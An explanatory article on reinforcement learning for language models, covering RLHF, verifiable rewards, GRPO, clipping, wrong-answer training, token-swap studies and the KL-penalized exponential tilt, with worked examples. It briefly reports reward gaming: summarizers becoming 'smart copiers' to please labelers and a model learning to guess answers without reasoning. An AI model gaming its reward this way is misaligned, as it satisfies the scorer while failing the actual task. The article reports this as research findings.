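# Reinforcement Learning on Language Model Outputs: How It Shifts Probability Toward Better Text, and Where It Stops

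## What is reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs?

Reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs trains the model in a repeated cycle. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. They first used it to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, and more recently to make models better at mathematics and programming.

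### A probability for every response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues set out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019):

$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

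Here x is the prompt and y is a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" a probability of 0.8 after "It", and "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 after "It is". The response "It is Canberra" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. If "Sydney" has probability 0.3 in the last position, "It is Sydney" has probability 0.12. Training that raises "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the whole correct response from 0.24 to 0.36.

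Software generates text by picking the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, then appending it and repeating. Two runs on the same prompt can differ at any token, and because every later probability depends on the earlier tokens, the resulting texts may be very different. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes the variation between runs.

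Any particular long text is very improbable. If each token in a thousand-token solution had probability 0.9, a model would produce that exact solution about once in 10⁴⁶ tries. The model's chance of solving a mathematics problem is the combined probability of all the texts that solve it, which can be large even though each one is rare.

A model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each response to a prompt is called a policy. The "base model" is the model before the reinforcement learning in question, whether it has only been pretrained or has also had other training.

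### The loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clean example because its developers started with a purely pretrained model and used almost nothing but reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model generated 16 answers to each question in mathematics, code or logic, and a program checked each one. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The model generated answers in batches of 8,192, and each batch supplied 16 updates of 512 answers, covering 32 questions each. The run lasted 10,400 updates, so the model learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers.

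In reinforcement learning, the model has no written solution to copy, which is the main difference from the other two kinds of training. In pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of the next token in existing text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model is good at continuing documents. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on example conversations. It keeps the pretraining objective but usually applies it only to the assistant's side of the conversation, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject. Tülu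 3 405B, which had supervised fine-tuning and further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two problems with training a model to match human text. The model has to spread its probability over all of that text, including the bad parts, and the objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error. Scoring whole responses avoids both problems. It also provides examples of what to avoid, taken from the model's own mistakes, which demonstrations lack. But a score carries very little information. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

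### Where the scores come from

The number a response receives is its reward. For qualities such as helpfulness it often comes from human preferences. People cannot read millions of responses, so developers show them a limited number of comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formulation the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their two scores:

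$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between outputs. The difference between two outputs' scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors, whose rankings of model outputs became the training data for the reward model.

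Human judgments of text are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. On one task, they agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers closely, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way choices. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so 77% may be close to the highest agreement achievable.

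When a problem has a definite right answer, a program can score the model's response. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between markers.

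A model can also judge responses. To build DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek needed scores for ordinary requests whose answers can't be checked. It had DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same family, compare pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because a judge model may favor whichever response comes first, and DeepSeek threw out the pairs without a clear winner. It then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the remaining 66,000 pairs. Lambert notes that much of the feedback in "human feedback" training now comes from AI.

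### History: from summaries to reasoning

In 2017, researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train agents in Atari games and simulated robots. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Five thousand human comparisons were enough to make the model's story continuations more cheerful or more vivid, and people preferred the vivid ones to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labelers seem to have treated it as a quick test of accuracy.

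A year later, Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. With length held equal, the preference for their summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points.

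InstructGPT (2022) extended the method from one task to the wide range of prompts that customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more that needed no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The drop suggests that better prompting alone could produce part of the improvement.

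In the same month, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied the loop to reasoning in *STaR* (2022), without a reward model. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on those as ordinary text, and repeated the process. They showed that this filtering approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, because wrong attempts are multiplied by zero and don't affect the training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

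STaR also has a limit that matters for later methods. The loop gets no signal from problems the model never solves, so the model stops improving once it solves no new ones. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. In their arithmetic test, the model at first solved under 1% of two-digit sums and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% right overall, on sums of up to five digits. In the runs that used hints, though, the model learned partly from text it had written after being shown the answer.

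The developers of the open model Tülu 3 coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in 2024, the year OpenAI introduced o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made a training recipe public. During training, one of the paper's models, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although the reward depended only on correctness and format. They were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

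For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on a filtered set that included the model's own good outputs, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that added the helpfulness and safety rewards. The AIME score was 59.0% after the first fine-tuning, 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning and 79.8% at the end. The RLHF Book, also by Lambert, puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model.

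According to the same book, that share has been growing across the field since then. Current leading models use the loop too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning", and the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning with pretraining and alignment as the work behind the model. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning in the training text for Claude Opus 5. These documents confirm the use of reinforcement learning, but finding out how much of a model's skill came from it requires experiments that compare the model before and after.

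### Measuring the change

A prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training raises A's probability to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.1.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the average of −log p over responses drawn from the model, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that always wrote A would have an entropy of zero. The base model has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the same as a fair coin, and training reduces it to 0.47 bits.

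KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Draw responses from the trained model, take the logarithm of the trained probability divided by the base probability, and average:

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero. The value depends on the direction, and averaging over the base model's responses instead, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.74 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.) Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize drift from the starting point.

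Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p on each try, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is 10%, and pass@10 is 65%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k with large k to find which problems a model can solve at all, since an average over single tries can hide a rare success.

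Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single try while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many tries. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but drops the second to zero. Average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, but with 50 tries per problem, the base model scores 99.5% on average and the trained model only 50%. Researchers disagree about whether real training does this. Allowing many tries also makes lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

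### Creating ability or drawing it out

When a model improves through this training, has it gained a new ability, or has it become more likely to use one it already had?

Lambert has long favored the second answer, which he calls "elicitation", for most training after pretraining, but he considers the question open for the large recent reinforcement learning runs. The RLHF Book compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, from which a good team can get a lot of performance over one season. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, hoping that unrestricted training would bring out new ways of reasoning, and they believe it did. But they also conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which is close to Lambert's view.

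Whether a base model "already had" a solution is a matter of degree. If it solves a problem once in fifty tries, then training that makes it succeed nearly every time has made a known solution reliable. If it would need 10⁴⁰ tries, its probability of success is still above zero, but hardly anyone would say it could solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct proof given an astronomical number of tries, so they count only what appears within about a thousand. Training can reward only the outputs the model samples, but each update changes what the model is likely to write next, so a solution that was out of reach in the first round may be within reach by the hundredth.

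## How does one update change what the model writes?

No part of a language model lists its possible responses with a probability beside each. The probabilities come out of the network's parameters. A training step can only adjust those parameters, and every response's probability shifts a little as a result. The aim is to raise the average reward the model would earn by answering the same prompt over and over:

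$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x, and r(y) is the reward for that response. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the model's accuracy on the prompt.

### The policy gradient

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities contribute:

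$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible text. But the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π equals π ∇log π. Substituting that in gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

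The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates it this way.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the formula as a product of two factors. The term ∇log π is the direction that makes a response more probable. The score sets how far to move, and a negative score reverses the direction. A third factor, π itself, is easy to overlook because it enters through sampling. A response the model writes one time in ten contributes to the update ten times as often, on average, as one it writes one time in a hundred.

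A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update splits into one term per token. The simpler algorithms give every token in a response the same score, including tokens that did not affect whether the answer was right.

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE does not update on wrong answers, and neither does STaR. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, note that its estimates are also noisy. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each response's reward. The result is the response's advantage, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The expected direction of the update stays the same. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the pushes toward all the responses cancel out when each is weighted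 by how often the response occurs, so subtracting a constant multiple of them has no effect on the expected direction.

### One step on four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and the model stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For a model this simple, the policy gradient for answer i is

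$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where z_i is the answer's logit and p_i its probability. A step of size 1 adds this number to each logit. The model starts with an accuracy of 10%, so J is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Reward minus J | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | −0.1 | −0.060 | 0.586 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | −0.1 | −0.030 | 0.302 |
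| C | 1 | 0.09 | +0.9 | +0.081 | 0.101 |
| D | 1 | 0.01 | +0.9 | +0.009 | 0.0105 |

The update raises accuracy from 10% to 11.2%. C and D are equally correct and have the same advantage, but C is nine times as likely, so its logit rises nine times as much. The ratio of C's probability to D's grows from 9:1 to about 9.7:1.

B is wrong and its logit falls, yet it becomes slightly more probable, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Weighted by probability, the logits fall by about 0.038 on average, mostly because A's falls so far. B's logit falls by 0.030, which is less than the average, so B gains some of the probability that A loses.

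B's gain is temporary, but D keeps falling further behind C. If small exact steps continue until accuracy reaches 90%, A ends up at about 5.4%, B at 4.6%, C at 89.4% and D at 0.6%. D finishes with less probability than it started with, even though C and D receive the same reward.

In a real network, all the answers share the same parameters, so an update toward C also changes the probability of answers that resemble C, and it could raise or lower the probability of D. The formula still applies to each choice of a next token, where the network computes one logit per candidate.

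### GRPO and clipping

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the group of G answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If 2 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If 14 are right, each right answer gets +0.38 and each wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in magnitude per answer, and the advantages always sum to zero.

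Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it no longer maximizes plain average accuracy. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the accuracy gradient gives a prompt a weight of ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the model's answers that are right, while GRPO uses the square root of that. A prompt with 2 right answers out of 16 therefore has 66% of the weight of a prompt with 8 under GRPO, compared with 44% under the unbiased rule. As a result, GRPO puts relatively more of each update into prompts the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

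Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers make several updates from each batch (16 for R1-Zero). After the first update, the model's probabilities differ from those it had when it wrote the answers. The algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Without a limit, this ratio can lead to destructively large updates, so GRPO uses one called clipping, which comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). With a 20% limit, for example, a token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it gets no further push up from that batch once it passes 0.12 if the answer was good, and no further push down once it falls below 0.08 if the answer was bad. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, sets the upper limit higher so that the probabilities of rare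 tokens can rise further.

GRPO originally also included a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning now turn it off.

### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning is a simpler method that doesn't use advantages. Like STaR, it trains the model on its own good answers as ordinary text. Where no check exists, a reward model can select the answers. Lambert counts rejection sampling among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, and says it has no standard implementation.

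Training on only the correct answers is closely related to the policy gradient. Ordinary training on a text raises its log-probability, so the first update follows the average of ∇log π over the correct answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE follows the same direction. In the four-answer example, the expected step is exactly ten times the one in the table, because the average includes only the 10% of answers that passed the filter. The methods diverge when developers keep training on the saved answers, since these still reflect what the older model tended to write.

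### What wrong answers add

Wrong answers are redundant when the update is averaged over all possible samples, because right answers alone give the correct direction. The probabilities of being right and being wrong add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. On average, pushing toward C and D therefore changes the four logits exactly as pushing away from A and B does.

Updates from single samples behave very differently. If the sample is A, one full-sized step away from it lowers A from 60% to 44%. Most of the lost probability goes to B, which is also wrong, and accuracy rises only to 11.9%. If the sample is B, the step away from it raises A to 81%, and accuracy falls to 8%. A wrong answer doesn't indicate where the probability should go, so the other logits rise in proportion to the probabilities they already have. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) calls this a "squeeze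 effect" and argues that updates on right and wrong answers both end up favoring the top-ranked candidate.

A single step toward C is much more direct and raises C's probability from 9% to 28%. The weakness of such a step is that it reinforces whichever right answer the model happened to write.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two signals separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialized in mathematics, on 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. In one run the model learned only from right answers, and in another only from wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one try and within 256 tries.

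| Training signal | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The wrong-answers run got nearly all of GRPO's improvement on single tries without ever reinforcing a correct solution. It also kept the base model's success rate over 256 tries on MATH, which the right-answers run did not. The AIME results over 256 tries are less solid because the exam has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

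Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why punishing mistakes does so little damage. The push on a token shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so the model keeps near-certain patterns such as grammar even when they appear in wrong answers. The pushes also stop once the model no longer fails a problem, which preserves the remaining variety in its answers. They also tried rewarding right answers while punishing wrong ones, but with the weight of right answers cut to a tenth. This scored 76.6% on MATH with one try and 96.7% with 256, both close to the best results.

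Training on wrong answers alone doesn't work for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. On the 7B Qwen math model, training on wrong answers alone did about as well over 32 tries as DAPO, which uses both right and wrong answers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. This fits the arithmetic, because repeatedly pushing probability away from likely tokens moves some of it to irrelevant ones. When trained on right answers alone, the same model learned to guess the answer without working it out. On the third model, which already had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, training on either kind alone made results worse. Of the weightings they tested on the math model, giving right answers half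 the weight of wrong ones worked best. The evidence therefore favors using both kinds with extra weight on wrong answers, at least for models that are already good at the task.

### When every answer gets the same score

GRPO learns from differences within a group. If all the answers to a prompt fail, the mean reward is zero, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this an "optimization dead zone". A group in which every answer is right teaches nothing either. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the chance of a wasted group as

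$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a 1% success rate, the chance that all 8 samples are wrong is 0.99⁸, or 92%. An even chance of at least one right answer takes 69 samples. With the 10% success rate of the four-answer example, 43% of groups of 8 are wasted because they contain no right answer.

A fixed penalty for each wrong answer, as in Zhu and colleagues' wrong-answers run, would still change the model when every answer in the group is wrong. But the probability taken from those answers would just go to whatever else was already likely.

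If training includes a KL penalty, only that penalty changes the model when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 MATH problems that a small Qwen model solved in either all or none of 512 tries. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems, so the updates mostly kept the model near its starting point.

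Wasted groups are common. Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any reinforcement learning, and on 51.4% of them it got all eight right or all eight wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems had worse relative performance, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the all-fail problems caused the poor performance, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

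DAPO discards the wasted groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, so it generates answers it never uses. Koyluoglu's alternative predicts in advance which problems will give mixed results. It groups problems into bins by how many of eight initial answers the model got right, tracks how much the scores in each bin currently vary, and draws mostly from the bins where they vary most. With this method, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% when prompts were chosen at random. DAPO needed about twice as many answers to reach the same accuracy. No selection rule helps with a problem that the model never solves, because such a problem produces no gradient.

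Updates from other problems can still enable the model to solve it. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries went from uniform scores to mixed ones during training.

### Where in a response the change lands

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but it changes some tokens' probabilities much more than others. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the update barely changes it. Right answers raise the probability of the phrases they contain and wrong answers lower it, so the effects roughly cancel for a phrase that appears equally often in both. Lasting changes are most likely where the model had real alternatives and the choice affected the outcome.

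*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how reinforcement learning changed the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model. It studied two trained versions, SimpleRL, which used GRPO, and another that used DAPO, which constrains the changes less. At each position in the trained models' solutions to AIME problems, the researchers compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave for the next token after the same preceding text. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. On average, it was largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes.

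Even where the two models clearly disagreed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Rare candidates also start slowly in the four-answer example, because each candidate's logit moves in proportion to its probability. Meng and colleagues caution that the few rare tokens that training promotes may still matter, because the stronger DAPO model has more of them.

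To find out whether these few positions account for the better scores, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models. In one direction the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold, the trained model chose the next token. In the other direction the trained model wrote and the base model chose at the points of disagreement. Swapping stopped after a set number of tokens, and the first model finished alone. These are the approximate numbers of swaps needed on AIME 2024 to reach the other model's accuracy:

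| Writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Share of response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the improvement doesn't depend on one or two crucial words. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable, and many meant the same thing to a human reader, but they still led to wrong solutions.

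Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied which of the borrowed tokens matter in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, again purely pretrained, with GRPO, which raised its single-try accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model sample its own tokens as usual, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. At those positions, they used the trained model's most likely token. These swaps occurred at about 4% of positions and brought accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, an easier test, the same rule recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

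Making the base model open with "Alright" recovers 35% of the gain without any help from the trained model. Swapping in the trained model's tokens at later positions adds another 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. To test whether these later swaps helped only by replacing a randomly sampled token with a fixed one, Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and positions but inserted the base model's own most probable token. Accuracy reached 14.7%, against 18.4% with the trained model's tokens, so most of the extra benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model supplied.

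Zhang and colleagues examined 9,099 replacements in 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Opening words, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6%. Some of the pauses were clearly useful. In one solution, the trained model inserted "Wait" after a total and then checked for double counting. But forcing "Wait" in wherever the base model started a new section after a formula reduced accuracy to 4.5%, less than half the base model's own accuracy. A learned rule might place it better, but the researchers didn't test one.

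The share of tokens swapped, 4%, doesn't measure how much training changed the model's behavior. The trained model uses its full network to read the whole text at every step and decide whether to replace a token and with what. Each swap also influences all the text after it. With swaps, the base model's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice its usual 3,248 and close to the trained model's 6,504.

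The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole response, in proportions that matched the mixture's single-try accuracy, solved only 61.5%. It is therefore possible to keep some of the useful choices that training taught the model without the loss of variety that came with them, though this method takes a lot of compute because it runs two models at every token.

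## What distribution is the training aiming at?

In the four-answer example, repeated gradient steps gave C nearly all the probability on correct answers and left D with less than it started with. The formula for a single step doesn't show where training would eventually settle, but when the objective includes a KL penalty, that end point has an exact formula.

### The exponential tilt

With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. For one prompt, that is

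$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the base model, π is any candidate distribution and the logarithm is natural. In RLHF, the base model has usually had supervised fine-tuning already.

To find the best π, write r(y) as β log e^{r(y)/β} and merge the two sums:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

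The denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice of π is π*. This distribution, called the exponential tilt, multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results.

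The rescaling cancels when one compares two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, their ratio stays exactly what it was in the base model.

With β = 0.5, the probability of a right answer in the four-answer example is multiplied by e², or 7.39, before rescaling. This raises accuracy from 10% to 45%. A β of about 0.23 would raise it to 90%, the accuracy at which we stopped the unpenalized gradient steps in the earlier calculation.

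| Answer | Reward | Base model | Tilt, β = 0.5 | Tilt, β = 0.23 | Gradient steps to 90%, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 36.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| B | 0 | 30% | 18.3% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| C | 1 | 9% | 40.6% | 81.0% | 89.4% |
| D | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

Both tilts keep C and D at 9 to 1. Without a penalty, the first gradient step widened the ratio to 9.7 to 1, and by 90% accuracy it was about 150 to 1. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule for a model with one logit per answer. When training maximizes average reward alone, the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

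$$p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, so C keeps pulling ahead of D. Continuing the example to 99% accuracy would bring their ratio to about 740 to 1. Sinha and colleagues say that KL penalties don't affect this rule as long as the objective is still expected reward. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective keeps the ratio.

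The penalty also explains why the tilt with β = 0.5 stops at 45%. At that point the average reward is 0.45 and the KL divergence is 0.41 nats, so the penalized total is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the base model. A model that was always right and kept the 9:1 ratio would have a reward of 1 but a divergence of 2.30 nats, for a total of −0.15, which is worse than the base model's.

### The Bayesian reading

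In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability based on evidence. The base model is the prior, the factor e^{r/β} is the evidence, and the tilt is the posterior.

Their derivation assumes that a response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability e^(r/β). A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards can't be above zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example meets this condition and leaves the tilt unchanged. With β = 0.5, a right answer then counts as optimal with probability e⁰ = 1 and a wrong one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

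This is like having a lenient examiner who passes every right answer and 13.5% of wrong ones. If the base model writes an answer and the examiner passes it, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.135} = 45\%$$

which is the accuracy of the tilt. A smaller β corresponds to a stricter examiner. As β approaches zero, no wrong answer passes, and the target becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed, which gives C 90% and D 10%. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove this limit for any reward of 0 or 1. Among all distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

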